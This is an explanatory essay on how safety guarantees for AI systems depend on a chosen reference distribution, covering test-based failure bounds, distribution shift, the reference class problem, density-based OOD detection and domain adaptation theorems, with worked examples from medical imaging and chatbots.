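# Who decides what counts as out of distribution in AI safety guarantees

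## What a safety guarantee covers and what "out of distribution" means

A safety guarantee for an AI system is a claim that the system's failure rate stays below a stated level under stated conditions. A hospital might buy a program that reads chest X-rays on the promise that it misses fewer than one case of pneumonia in a hundred among adult patients. If the hospital then runs the program on children's X-rays, the guarantee doesn't cover them, and the readings may be equally good or much worse. Engineers call such inputs *out of distribution*, or OOD.

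The line is easy to see with children because every chart gives the patient's age, but most lines are harder to draw. The adults at one hospital may be older and sicker than those in the developer's tests, or the hospital may use a different make of scanner, and someone has to decide how much difference the guarantee allows. That decision often affects whether responsibility for a failure falls on the developer, because the guarantee covered the case, or on the hospital, because it went beyond the guarantee. Researchers disagree about whether statistical methods can determine where the line falls or whether people have to decide.

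### Distributions and how they shift

A *distribution* describes which inputs can occur and how often each occurs. For a fair die, each of the six faces comes up a sixth of the time. The distribution for a chatbot would have to cover topics, languages, lengths of conversation and much else. Software engineers have long used a version of this idea, called an *operational profile*. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a probability distribution of the inputs to a software system, giving the relative frequency of each in actual operation. Two groups of customers who send a chatbot the same kinds of request in different proportions therefore have different distributions.

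Developers see only samples from a distribution. Standard methods assume that these samples are independent and identically distributed, meaning that they all come from the same distribution and that one draw doesn't influence the next. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) observe that developers often extend this assumption to training, testing and use together, which engineers call the closed-world assumption.

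When that assumption fails, the result is a *distribution shift*, a difference between the distribution a system was trained or tested on and the one it is used on. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* distinguishes three common forms. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same, as when a program that learned to tell cats from dogs in photographs has to sort cartoons. In label shift, the share of each outcome changes, as when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same. In concept shift, the link between input and outcome changes, as when psychiatrists revise the criteria for a mental illness and the same patient gets a different diagnosis.

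A team can introduce a shift without noticing when it gathers its data. Some of the chapter's writers once advised a start-up that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. The company had plenty of samples from patients but few from healthy men of the same age, so it collected blood from university students. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly because the students and patients differed in age, hormone levels, diet and alcohol consumption. Healthy and sick men in a real clinic would not differ in that way, and the writers told the company that the usual corrections were unlikely to fix the data.

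### The four parts of a guarantee

An outsider can check a guarantee only if it specifies four things: a system, a failure to avoid, a bound on how often that failure occurs, and a *reference distribution*, the distribution of situations for which the claim holds. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) gives an example with all four. A company accepts a particular version of a chatbot that answers customers' billing questions only if tests show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 2.5% of billing-dispute conversations end in a serious failure for customers with a specified pattern of use. Zhao uses the 2.5% as an illustration, not a recommendation.

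Each part involves choices. Zhao treats the system as the language model plus its standing instructions, the documents it can look up, the filters and the routing of requests. A change in any of these can make old evidence less relevant. A serious failure might be materially wrong billing advice or a leak of private account data, but a person or another model has to detect it, and both make mistakes.

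It also matters whether a failure rate counts prompts or responses. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example from Anthropic's published report on its model Claude 2. On 4 of 328 test prompts, the model gave a response that evaluators rated more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of those were harmful. Readers therefore cannot calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which is the rate that matters to users.

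Aviation has long had numerical bounds on failure. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites a limit of one failure per billion operating hours for a critical function such as flight control. It finds no comparable figure in the major AI rules, including the EU's AI Act. These rules require risk to be acceptable but don't define an acceptable level numerically. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists quantitative risk bounds, like those for jet engines and nuclear reactors, as a research goal. It concluded that existing methods could not give strong assurances about the behaviour of the most advanced AI systems.

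The reference distribution can be estimated from past use or chosen by declaration. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) describes a method for assessing teams of AI agents that accepts either a log of actual use or a profile that the team declares. A short log leaves a wide range of possible mixes of uses, and the method carries that uncertainty into the final claim. Engineers and lawmakers have their own kinds of written declaration, such as the *operational design domain*, a list of the conditions in which a system's designers mean it to work, and the *intended purpose*, which in EU law is the use that a provider specifies for its system.

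### How tests support a bound

Suppose a system fails on a share *p* of inputs, and a tester draws *n* inputs independently from the reference distribution. Each test passes with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the tester sees no failures, the usual 5% cut-off rejects any value of *p* that would give this result a probability below 5%. The largest value not rejected solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For small *p* the solution is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

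Running 3,000 tests without a failure supports a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence (Kaur's exact figure is 2,995). The confidence level describes the procedure. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000 or worse, all 3,000 tests would pass at most one time in twenty.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to fellow surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero deaths in their series of operations. A surgeon with 100 uneventful operations can rule out a complication rate above 3%, but not a lower one. The same calculation applies to AI. Even if a model refuses all 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely used public set, the result can at best support a bound of 0.57%, or roughly 1 in 174. Zhao's chatbot would need about 120 flawless conversations. An aircraft function with a limit of one failure per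 billion hours would need three billion hours without a failure, or more than 300,000 years, which is why nobody certifies flight software by testing alone.

The rule has two conditions, and testers can easily miss both. One is that the test prompts must be independent. People often write many variants of a few templates, and a model that handles one variant will probably handle the others. Kaur calculates that with 25 variants per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 among them, a set of prompts provides about 29% as much information as the same number of independent prompts. On that estimate, 3,000 such prompts are equivalent to fewer than 900 independent ones, and the bound they support is closer to 1 in 300 than 1 in 1,000.

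The other condition is that the tests come from the reference distribution. Kaur makes the general point that a clean result under one distribution puts no upper limit on the failure rate under another unless an assumption links the two.

### One system under two mixes of inputs

Suppose a system fails on 0.01% of routine inputs and 5% of hard ones, and its developer promises a failure rate of no more than 0.1%. Whether the system meets that limit depends on the mix of routine and hard inputs.

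If 1% of inputs are hard, the overall rate is 0.99 × 0.01% + 0.01 × 5%, or about 0.06%, which is within the limit the developer promised. If 20% of inputs are hard, the same system's overall rate is 0.80 × 0.01% + 0.20 × 5%, or about 1.0%, which is ten times the limit.

| Share of hard inputs | Overall failure rate | Promise of at most 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.06% | kept |
| 1.8% | 0.1% | at the limit |
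| 20% | 1.0% | broken |

The promise gives way early. It fails once hard inputs pass about 1.8% of the total, a change that a deployer could easily overlook.

No single input in the 20% mix is strange. Hard inputs occurred in the 1% mix too, and the system failed on them at the same rate. The only change is that they are now 20 times as likely, a figure statisticians call the *density ratio*. A monitor that checks inputs one at a time for anything unfamiliar could pass every one of them while the failure rate rose seventeenfold.

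The tester's choice of inputs has the same effect. A tester who drew 3,000 routine inputs would see no failures about three times in four, and could then truthfully report a failure rate bound of 1 in 1,000 for routine inputs, though that bound would not cover hard ones. A tester who drew 3,000 inputs from the 20% mix would expect around 30 failures.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives a similar example of a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, and whose seller promises 90% accuracy in Germany. One tester measures 94% on 900 cats and 100 dogs, while another measures 86%, below the promised accuracy, on 100 cats and 900 dogs. With Germany's actual ratio of roughly four cats to three dogs, the figure is 90.7%. Either tester could have reached it by weighting the results to that ratio, but only after agreeing that German pets were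 the right population.

These figures are invented, but real models show gaps just as wide. Zhao reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another, so its estimated reliability depended substantially on the assumed share of each. The reliability of conventional software also depends on what users do, because that determines how often each fault causes a failure. An older study of nine large IBM products, which Zhao also cites, found that about a third of the observed faults would each cause a failure only once in some 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred of those faults prevents fewer failures than removing one that causes a failure every five years.

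### Training, test and reference

"Out of distribution" means not covered by a particular distribution, and much confusion arises because people don't say which one they mean. It could be the training distribution, which the system's training examples came from; the test distribution, which the examples used to measure it came from; or the reference distribution, which the safety claim is about.

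Researchers use "out of distribution" (OOD) in different ways. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) defines OOD inputs by their difference from the training distribution, and adds that the application should determine what "distribution" means. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) says the problem arises whenever the training and test distributions differ. The benchmark paper *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) calls for first defining a reference distribution, and reports finding no such definition in earlier work, including the founding papers. Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, consider the ambiguity itself a risk, because people may mistake progress in limited cases for progress on OOD data in general.

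The three can differ for a single input. Hodge and colleagues describe a traffic-sign detector for cars on the European market. A Chinese road sign lies outside the conditions its designers promised to handle, so it is OOD for the reference distribution and no guarantee applies. A rare European sign that appeared in only a handful of training images falls within those conditions, so a failure on it counts against the guarantee even if the model never learned it. Conversely, a language model may have been trained on a great deal of medical text while its developer's safety claim excludes medical advice.

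Test prompts can differ from what users actually send, even when no one intends it. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real queries from chatbot users and found the test prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The comparison covers only ordinary traffic, and the test prompts may well be closer to what attackers send. But a developer who cites tests on these prompts to support a claim about everyday use is making a promise about a distribution they didn't test.

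### Who has a stake in the line

Several parties have an interest in where the reference distribution ends. The *developer* (the "provider" in EU law) builds the system and places it on the market. The *deployer*, such as a hospital or an employer, uses it under its own authority. A *regulator* may set conditions for its sale or use. The *user* works with the system directly and often knows best what the inputs are like. The people affected, such as patients or job applicants, may never learn that a guarantee existed or what it left out.

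A narrow reference distribution favors the developer, because it makes the guarantee easier to meet and leaves others responsible for more of the failures. A deployer will usually want a wide one.

Suppose the developer in the example above tested on the 1% mix, and a specialist clinic then sends the system 20% hard inputs. The clinic sees ten times the failures it expected. The developer can say that the guarantee never covered such a mix, and the clinic can reply that the developer had tested every kind of input the clinic sent. Both statements are true, and the test results cannot settle the dispute unless the guarantee specified a mix.

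There are three main positions on how to settle what counts as out of distribution. Some treat the boundary as a fact for statisticians to measure. Detectors such as *p-DkNN* (2022) apply this approach by running hypothesis tests on a neural network's internal representations of each input. Others treat the boundary as a judgment, and cite in support the thesis of *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions* (2024) that "there is no such thing as a true data-generating distribution". Levy and Perl combine the two approaches by having an authority first set the tolerated failure rate and the range of inputs, which they call a normative act, and then using statistical tools to estimate whether the system stays within the limit.

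## Arguments over whether "in distribution" is a fact

Under the simplest definition, an input is out of distribution (OOD) if it comes from any distribution other than the one that supplied the training data, so the boundary would be a matter of fact. Farquhar and Gal call this definition "difference-in-distribution" and criticise it. They instead divide OOD data into transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions.

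The program that reads chest X-rays can illustrate all four types of distribution. Blurring or darkening its training films produces a transformed distribution. Films from another hospital form a related one. A complement distribution contains kinds of input that were not in the training data, such as knee X-rays. A researcher constructs a synthetic distribution, for instance from computer-generated films with an artificial shadow over one lung.

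A hospital would want the program to read a slightly blurred film, or one from across town, about as well as any other, but to reject a film of a knee. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives an example of a broad definition that covers both kinds of case. For a classifier of cats and dogs, it counts foxes and ducks as OOD, but also any breed of dog missing from the training photographs. The classifier has no correct label for a fox, but "dog" is correct for an unfamiliar breed, and a customer would probably expect that answer.

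Difference in distribution is also too broad a criterion, since any two real groups differ in something and a large enough sample will nearly always reveal it. Suppose 50% of the patients at one hospital are women and 51% at another. With 1,000 records from each, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 percentage points, so a test will usually not detect the difference. With 100,000 records from each, the standard error falls to 0.22 points and the test will almost certainly detect it, even though only the number of records has changed.

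A tester can instead check whether the difference exceeds some tolerance, but someone has to set the tolerance, and the right one depends on the variable. One percentage point more women may have no effect on the failure rate, but in the earlier example of routine and hard inputs, raising the share of hard inputs by one point, from 1% to 2%, was enough to break the developer's promise.

### Whether data about people have a true distribution

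In *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, Benedikt Höltgen and Robert Williamson raise the more basic objection that no fixed distribution generates data about people. Machine-learning theory usually assumes that such a distribution exists and that a good model approximates it.

One could define the distribution as the actual frequencies in a whole population, such as everyone in the United States over ten years. But that requires a reason to choose ten years over twenty. If only a few people share a detailed profile, the proportion of them who commit a crime may be quite different over the longer period. Höltgen and Williamson tested how much such choices matter by training models to predict income from US census data, some on 2017 alone and others on 2014 to 2017. Both sets were about equally accurate on people surveyed in 2018, so overall accuracy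 gave no reason to prefer either period. Yet for around 10% of those people, the predictions of the more finely tuned models differed by at least 10%.

Even with the period fixed, the frequencies may not be what anyone wants to learn. Suppose only three people among millions share a very favourable financial profile, and two of them default on a loan. The "true" chance of default for that profile would be two in three, and a bank that relied on that figure would turn away some of its best customers.

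Höltgen and Williamson replace the generating distribution with finite populations. They picture an urn that holds everyone of interest, from which the developer draws some people for training without putting them back. They prove that, if the training set is large enough and the class of models is limited enough, a model's error on the people drawn will be close to its error on the rest for the vast majority of possible draws. They prove this by counting draws, without assuming any underlying probabilities.

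Developers still need an assumption about the future. Last year's patients aren't drawn at random from a group that also contains next year's, so developers need some reason to think that the actual split between them resembles most of the possible splits. Höltgen and Williamson accept this, but they object that talk of a true distribution hides the choice of population, which they think developers should state and defend.

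They allow the idealisation for gambling devices and for computer programs that generate random numbers. The odds on a roulette wheel stay much the same whatever else an ordinary player learns, which is why casinos can profit from it. Even that stability has limits, since the mathematicians Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon beat the wheel with home-made devices.

The argument is narrower than the slogan that there is no true distribution. It mainly concerns predictions about people, so it has less force against a guarantee for, say, the noise in a sensor. Many facts also remain even if the argument is right. For example, a program misreads a definite share of the films taken at a named hospital in 2026, and someone could work out that share by counting.

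### One case in several classes

A named population still contains many smaller ones, and a single case belongs to several of them at once. The probability assigned to the case can depend on which one is used, a difficulty philosophers call the *reference class problem*. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) illustrates it with an old example about a rodeo. Of the 1,000 people who attended, only 10 paid. The crowd included ten Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. The chance that he didn't pay is 99% based on the whole crowd, 10% based on the scouts and 33% based on the Canadians.

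(The totals happen to give Alfred away. Nine paying scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, one more than the number who paid, so the only person in both groups must have paid. Real cases rarely come with such a check.)

In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek separates two problems. The metaphysical problem is what Alfred's probability really is. Hájek dissolves it by treating every probability as conditional. Alfred has one probability given that he is a scout and another given that he is Canadian, and neither is *the* probability. The epistemological problem is which of these probabilities should guide someone making a decision about Alfred, and Hájek concedes that this problem remains.

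Failure rates work the same way. Suppose the X-ray program misses pneumonia in 0.5% of adults, 2% of patients over 80 and 4% of patients whose films come from a portable scanner. If it misses pneumonia in an 82-year-old whose film came from a portable scanner, all three rates apply, so the developer and the family's lawyer can each quote the one that helps their case.

Choosing the narrowest class that fits the patient doesn't solve the problem, because narrower classes contain fewer tests and so give weaker bounds. Of the 3,000 flawless tests behind a bound of 1 in 1,000, perhaps only 30 involved patients over 80 with portable scans, and the bound for that group would be about 1 in 10.

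### What "representative" means

Developers often defend a test set by calling it representative, but the word has no single meaning. In surveys published in 1979, the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller found six uses of it, and *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (2022) applies them to AI. A writer may mean that the sample is a miniature of the population, that it covers every part of the population, that its members are typical or ideal cases, or that no selective force shaped it. The word may also stand in for a sampling method that the writer describes later, or it may only be praise. The 2022 paper adds two uses from AI research. The word can describe synthetic data that imitate a target population, or it can be used so vaguely that it means almost nothing.

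A developer can truthfully call either of two test sets "representative", depending on which meaning of the word is used, even if the sets give very different results. For the system with routine and hard inputs, a set of 3,000 that matched the developer's mix would include 30 hard inputs and have an expected failure rate of 0.06%. A set designed for coverage might include 1,500 of each kind and have an expected failure rate of 2.5%, about forty times as high.

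*Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) traces the hope for a sample that is right in every respect to Anders Kiaer, who proposed representative sampling to the International Statistical Institute in 1895. Kiaer compared a sample to a small barrel whose contents match those of a large one in whatever direction one probes them. Chasalow and Levy point out that no sample can achieve this, partly because it would have to match on combinations of variables as well as on each variable separately. Twenty yes-or-no attributes produce more than a million combinations, far more than the number of examples in most test sets, so someone has to choose which attributes to match.

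Random sampling lets a tester estimate the failure rate and its margin of error without first deciding which attributes matter, provided every member of the population has a known chance of selection. In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman applied the word "representative" to this method of sampling rather than to the sample. The method is one of the best arguments for treating the boundary as a matter of fact, but it needs a population to draw from, such as a hospital's list of last year's films. Nobody has such a list for next year's conversations with a chatbot.

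### Why rarity cannot settle the matter

Flagging improbable inputs may not let software avoid these choices. For a continuous measurement such as brightness, any exact value has probability zero, so engineers instead estimate the training data's *probability density*, which is probability per unit of measurement, and treat low-density inputs as OOD. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that this can fail even when the estimate is perfect, because density depends on how engineers encode the data.

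Suppose a sensor reading *x* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Its density is 1 everywhere, so no reading is rarer than another. A second engineer stores the square of each reading, *y* = *x*². This loses no information, since the square root of *y* is *x*. But squaring crowds small readings together and spreads large ones apart. The chance that a stored value is below *y* is the chance that the original reading is below √*y*, which is √*y*. The density of the stored values is the slope of √*y*, which is 1/(2√*y*).

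The reading *x* = 0.1 becomes *y* = 0.01, where the density is 5. The reading *x* = 0.9 becomes *y* = 0.81, where the density is about 0.56. The first now looks nine times as normal as the second, although the sensor and its readings have not changed. An alarm for the 5% of readings with the lowest density would flag those above *x* = 0.95. If the engineer had stored (1 − *x*)² instead, the same alarm would flag those below *x* = 0.05.

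Le Lan and Dinh prove more generally that, for almost any ranking of inputs from normal to strange, there is a lossless re-encoding whose densities reproduce it. Cameras, image compression and resizing all affect how an image is encoded, though engineers rarely choose an encoding to deceive anyone. With text, someone must similarly decide whether two prompts that differ only in a word's ending count as one input or two.

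The density ratio from the previous section escapes the problem. Suppose the readings in use have density 2*x*, so that high readings are more common than they were in testing. Squaring changes both densities by the same factor, and the factor cancels:

| Encoding | Stored value | Density in testing | Density in use | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| *x* | 0.9 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
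| *y* = *x*² | 0.01 | 5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| *y* = *x*² | 0.81 | 0.56 | 1 | 1.8 |

A shift between two distributions can be a fact that doesn't depend on how the data is encoded, and under further assumptions theorems can bound the extra failures it may cause. But the ratio compares two distributions, so "unusual" has to mean "more common here than in a reference distribution", and someone has to choose that reference.

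### Defining the boundary by performance

If neither difference nor rarity settles what counts as out of distribution, another test could be whether the system still works. In *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, Valentin (2022) considers a program that estimates an aircraft's position from photographs of a runway. Suppose an eagle appears in the corner of one photograph, and no training image contained an eagle. Strictly, the photograph could not have come from the training distribution, yet the program should handle it easily. Valentin concludes that "out of distribution" is often a misnomer.

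Valentin also finds a written list of conditions, such as clear skies and an altitude between 300 and 3,000 feet, inadequate. One can always add another condition, and even a precise list gives little assurance that the model will perform well within it. Valentin instead imagines retraining the model many times with different random starting points, settings or designs. An input then counts as in distribution if it has a true answer, the models' uncertainty estimates are reliable for it, and their predictions are close to one another.

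Guerin and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor should be judged by how well it discards wrong predictions, and that good scores on OOD detection can give a false impression of safety. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) likewise found, in tests on radar images, that how unusual the data looked was a poor guide to whether a classifier still worked.

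However, using this definition to set the boundary of a guarantee has serious drawbacks, because it ties the boundary to one way of building a system. The same photograph may be in distribution for one company's product and out of distribution for its competitor's, and retraining can change the boundary again. Valentin intends this, but a regulator then has no common range of conditions in which to compare the two products.

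It is also hard to apply in use, when nobody yet knows the true answer. Agreement among models is an imperfect substitute. Valentin notes that simple linear models trained on similar data will extend much the same line far beyond that data, so they will agree while all being wrong. Reliable uncertainty brings back the reference class problem, because someone has to choose the group of predictions over which reliability is measured. For example, a model's confidence is reliable over a group if the model is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence.

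The greatest loss is that developers become harder to hold responsible for errors. Suppose a developer guarantees the runway program "in distribution", and the program gives a badly wrong position on a clear day. If the retrained models disagree about that photograph, the developer can declare it OOD afterwards, and the error doesn't break the guarantee. If the guarantee covered all clear days, the same error would count as a failure. A buyer needs to know before the flight which conditions the guarantee covers, in terms that don't depend on how well the system performs.

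### What data can settle

Those who treat the boundary as a fact can accept much of this and still reasonably argue that choosing a population doesn't make every later claim about it a matter of opinion. Once a hospital names last year's adult patients as the reference population, it can check its records to see who belongs and use a random sample to estimate how far this year's patients differ. Some choices of population also lead to poor predictions, and data can reveal which ones.

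Roth and Tolbert make the second point precise. Suppose two models estimate the risk that the X-ray program will misread each film. On one group of 1,000 films, the first model's estimates average 2% and the second's average 8%, so they predict about 20 and 80 errors. Doctors recheck the films and find 75, which shows that the first model is wrong for this group. If they had found 50, both models would have been wrong. No count can match both predictions, so when two models' average estimates for a large group differ this much, checking the group will show that at least one is wrong. The developer can correct that model and repeat the process until few large disagreements remain.

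Applied to the census models, this method would collect the people on whom the two models disagreed and separate those to whom the first model gave higher estimates from those to whom it gave lower ones. It would then compare the predictions for each group with actual incomes. If the groups were large enough, at least one model would be wrong about each group. Roth and Tolbert don't claim to settle individual cases. For the 82-year-old with the portable scan, there may be no large enough group to check.

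Höltgen and Williamson object that work of this kind assumes a stable distribution that one can keep sampling from and a fixed set of recorded attributes. The objection matters most when a system moves to a new place. Corrections that doctors made with last year's films may not suit next year's patients, and no comparison can reveal a problem with one make of scanner if the hospital never recorded the make. But Roth and Tolbert's method does work within a stable population with good records, and it shows that some reference classes are better than others.

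Data can refute a claim about a population. If a developer asserts that five test hospitals resemble a specialist clinic, the clinic can check that prediction by counting errors. But a developer who promises accurate readings only for adults has predicted nothing about children. Films from a children's ward could show how well the program reads them, and might make the restriction look foolish or wise, but they can't determine whether the developer, the hospital or a regulator should extend the promise.

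## What the theorems prove and what someone must assume

A developer who has tested a system in one setting would like to know how well it will work in another without repeating all the tests. Two branches of machine-learning theory cover when that is possible. *Domain adaptation* concerns a particular new setting, from which the developer has inputs but few or no correct answers. *Domain generalization* concerns learning from several known settings to perform well in unseen ones. In both, a *domain* is a distribution of inputs together with a rule that gives the right answer for each. The theorems extend test results to new settings only if a person supplies a number, list or sample that the tests don't contain.

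### From one hospital to another

The best-known bound comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It applies to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film shows pneumonia. Leaving sampling error aside, it reads:

error in use ≤ error in testing + ½ × divergence + λ

The *divergence* measures how much the two settings differ, relative to the kind of model the developer uses. Any two models of that kind disagree on some fraction of the tested hospital's films and some fraction of the new hospital's. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those two fractions that any pair produces. λ (lambda) is the lowest combined error that any single model of that kind achieves, counting its error rate in the tested setting plus its error rate in the new one.

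The proof compares the developer's program, *h*, with the best joint model, *h\**. Wherever *h* is wrong on a new film, either *h\** is also wrong or the two disagree, so the error of *h* in use is at most the error of *h\** in use plus their rate of disagreement there. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement in testing by at most half the divergence. When they disagree on a test film, one of them must be wrong, so their rate of disagreement in testing is at most the sum of their test errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

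Suppose the program misread 1% of the test films, the largest gap is 3 percentage points, and the best joint model misreads 0.5% of films at the tested hospital and 1.5% at the new one. Then λ is 2%, and the program will misread at most 6% of the new hospital's films.

The developer can measure the 1% from labelled films. They can estimate the divergence from unlabelled films by training a classifier to tell the two hospitals' films apart. The better the classifier does, the larger the divergence. But nobody can work out λ without labelled films from the new hospital, because one of its two parts is an error rate there. Ben-David and colleagues concede that anyone with enough labelled data to estimate λ accurately wouldn't need to adapt a model from elsewhere.

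So someone has to assume that λ is small. In their experiments, which classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative, the researchers took it to be negligible. They reasoned that a single good classifier probably exists for all products, because reviewers use much the same words to praise a novel as a deep fryer. That is a sensible judgment about English, but the researchers couldn't confirm it from the unlabelled reviews.

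The developer also chooses the model class, which affects both terms. Enlarging the class adds pairs of models that might disagree, so the divergence either rises or stays the same. It also adds candidates for the best joint model, which can lower λ but cannot raise it.

Even with λ set to zero, the bound was too high to be useful for the reviews. With clothing as the new setting, the estimated distance from books or DVDs was by itself well above ½, the error rate of a coin toss. The full theorem also adds a term for sampling error, 4√((2*d* ln 2*m* + ln(2/δ))/*m*), where *d* measures the complexity of the models, *m* is the number of unlabelled examples from each setting and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. The review classifiers had a *d* of 1,601, and there were at least 5,000 unlabelled reviews of each kind of product. With 5,000 of each, the term is nearly 10 at 95%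 confidence, although an error rate can't exceed 1. Reducing the term to one percentage point would take about 12 billion reviews of each kind.

A guarantee also requires an estimate of the difference between the settings that is high enough to satisfy the theorem. The classifier that tells the settings apart gives an estimate that is too low, and computing a high enough one is intractable for common types of model. Ben-David and colleagues used their approximation only to guide training, where it worked well. Classifiers made more errors on products more distant from those they were trained on, and the mix of training data that minimised the approximate bound also gave low error in practice. By their calculation, once a developer had about 3,130 labelled clothing reviews, no quantity of other reviews would improve the classifier. A hospital that labelled a similar number of its own films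 could measure the failure rate directly.

### What goes wrong without the assumptions

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that no algorithm can do without λ. They considered three assumptions that researchers often make: the divergence is small, λ is small, and the shift is a covariate shift, so that the right answer for each input stays the same. A small divergence and a small λ are together enough for successful learning, but covariate shift combined with only one of them is not.

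A simplified version of their example shows why. Suppose a program reduces each film to a whole number from 0 to 99 and calls the patient ill if the number falls below some cut-off. The test films all have odd numbers and come from healthy patients, while the films in use all have even numbers and come from ill patients. Such a program can barely distinguish the two sets, because any stretch of the scale contains the same share of each to within 2 percentage points. Each film has only one right answer, so this is a covariate shift. Yet a program that calls everyone healthy makes no errors in testing and is wrong about every patient in use.

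The bound still holds, because even the best single cut-off for both settings gets 98% of one of them wrong. The bound's three terms are 0%, 2% and 98%, which add up to the 100% error that occurs.

The proof rules out every algorithm by using two possible worlds. The even-numbered films come from ill patients in one and from healthy patients in the other. The labelled test films and the unlabelled new ones are the same in both worlds, so an algorithm can't tell which world it is in. The error rates of any program it produces add up to 100% across the two worlds, so the program is wrong at least half the time in one of them.

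The same paper casts doubt on a popular remedy, giving extra weight to test examples that resemble the inputs in use. It describes two cases with identical test data and unlabelled inputs. In one, reweighting cuts the error from 100% to almost 0%, and in the other it raises the error from 0% to almost 100%.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues wanted assumptions that an expert in the subject could judge, and thought very few of the assumptions in use met that standard. A radiologist can probably tell whether pneumonia looks alike on two makes of scanner, but would struggle to estimate λ. Even very strong assumptions may not help much. Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that, under such assumptions, the number of samples needed can still grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. This is a problem for images and text, where that number is huge, although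 they also found settings where most of the samples could be unlabelled and therefore cheap.

### Programs that may refuse

A newer line of theory drops the assumption that the two settings are close and lets the program decline to answer. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions. A *TDS learner* takes a batch of unlabelled inputs from the new setting and either rejects the whole batch or produces a classifier whose error there is at most some chosen ε. A *PQ learner* rejects inputs one at a time. It may reject at most a fraction ε of inputs from the training distribution, and the probability that it accepts an input from the new setting and misclassifies it must also be at most ε.

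This is an advance on having to assume how large the divergence is. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) gives efficient batch-rejecting methods for simple neural networks with one hidden layer, and proves that any classifier they accept has nearly the lowest possible error.

Klivans and colleagues prove that any efficient method for rejecting batches can be turned into an efficient method for rejecting single inputs. Without assumptions about the training distribution, both tasks are as hard as a learning problem that researchers have long been unable to solve efficiently, even for *halfspaces*, which are rules that divide inputs with a single flat boundary. The difficulty for halfspaces disappears if, before seeing the new setting, the learner can ask for the right answers to inputs it chooses. For the X-ray program, that would mean paying radiologists to label whatever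 films the algorithm requested.

People still have to supply an assumption and a decision. The assumption is that a single rule, from a class the developer has named, gives the right answers in both settings. The odd and even films violate it, and a program that relied on it could accept the new films and misread them all. The decision is how much refusal to tolerate. A TDS learner only has to accept when the two distributions are identical, and real ones never quite are, so it could reject every new hospital and still meet the definition. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, note the extreme case of a monitor that warns about every input, which makes the system safe but useless.

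### How much likelier an input can become

A different bound needs neither λ nor a class of models. Safety engineers define a failure rate as an average over inputs, each weighted by how often it occurs. Bensalem and colleagues point out that this matches the measure in IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics. Write *p*(*x*) for the probability of input *x* in testing, *q*(*x*) for its probability in use and *f*(*x*) for the chance that the system fails on it. If no input is more than *W* times likelier in use than in testing, then *q*(*x*) ≤ *W* × *p*(*x*), and

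failure rate in use = Σ *q*(*x*) *f*(*x*) ≤ *W* × Σ *p*(*x*) *f*(*x*) = *W* × failure rate in testing

In the earlier example of routine and hard inputs, the share of hard ones rose from 1% to 20%, so *W* is 20. The tested rate of 0.06% gives a bound of 1.2%, which would be close enough to the actual rate of about 1.0% to satisfy most engineers.

The proof assumes that *f*(*x*) is the same in both settings, which is a form of the covariate shift assumption. It also takes *W* as given, though no one can determine *W* from test data. If a troublesome kind of request makes up one in a million test inputs but one in a hundred inputs in use, *W* is at least 10,000, and 3,000 tests would almost certainly include no such request. Small changes also multiply. If 20 independent features of a prompt each become 1.2 times as common, a prompt with all 20 becomes about 38 times as common.

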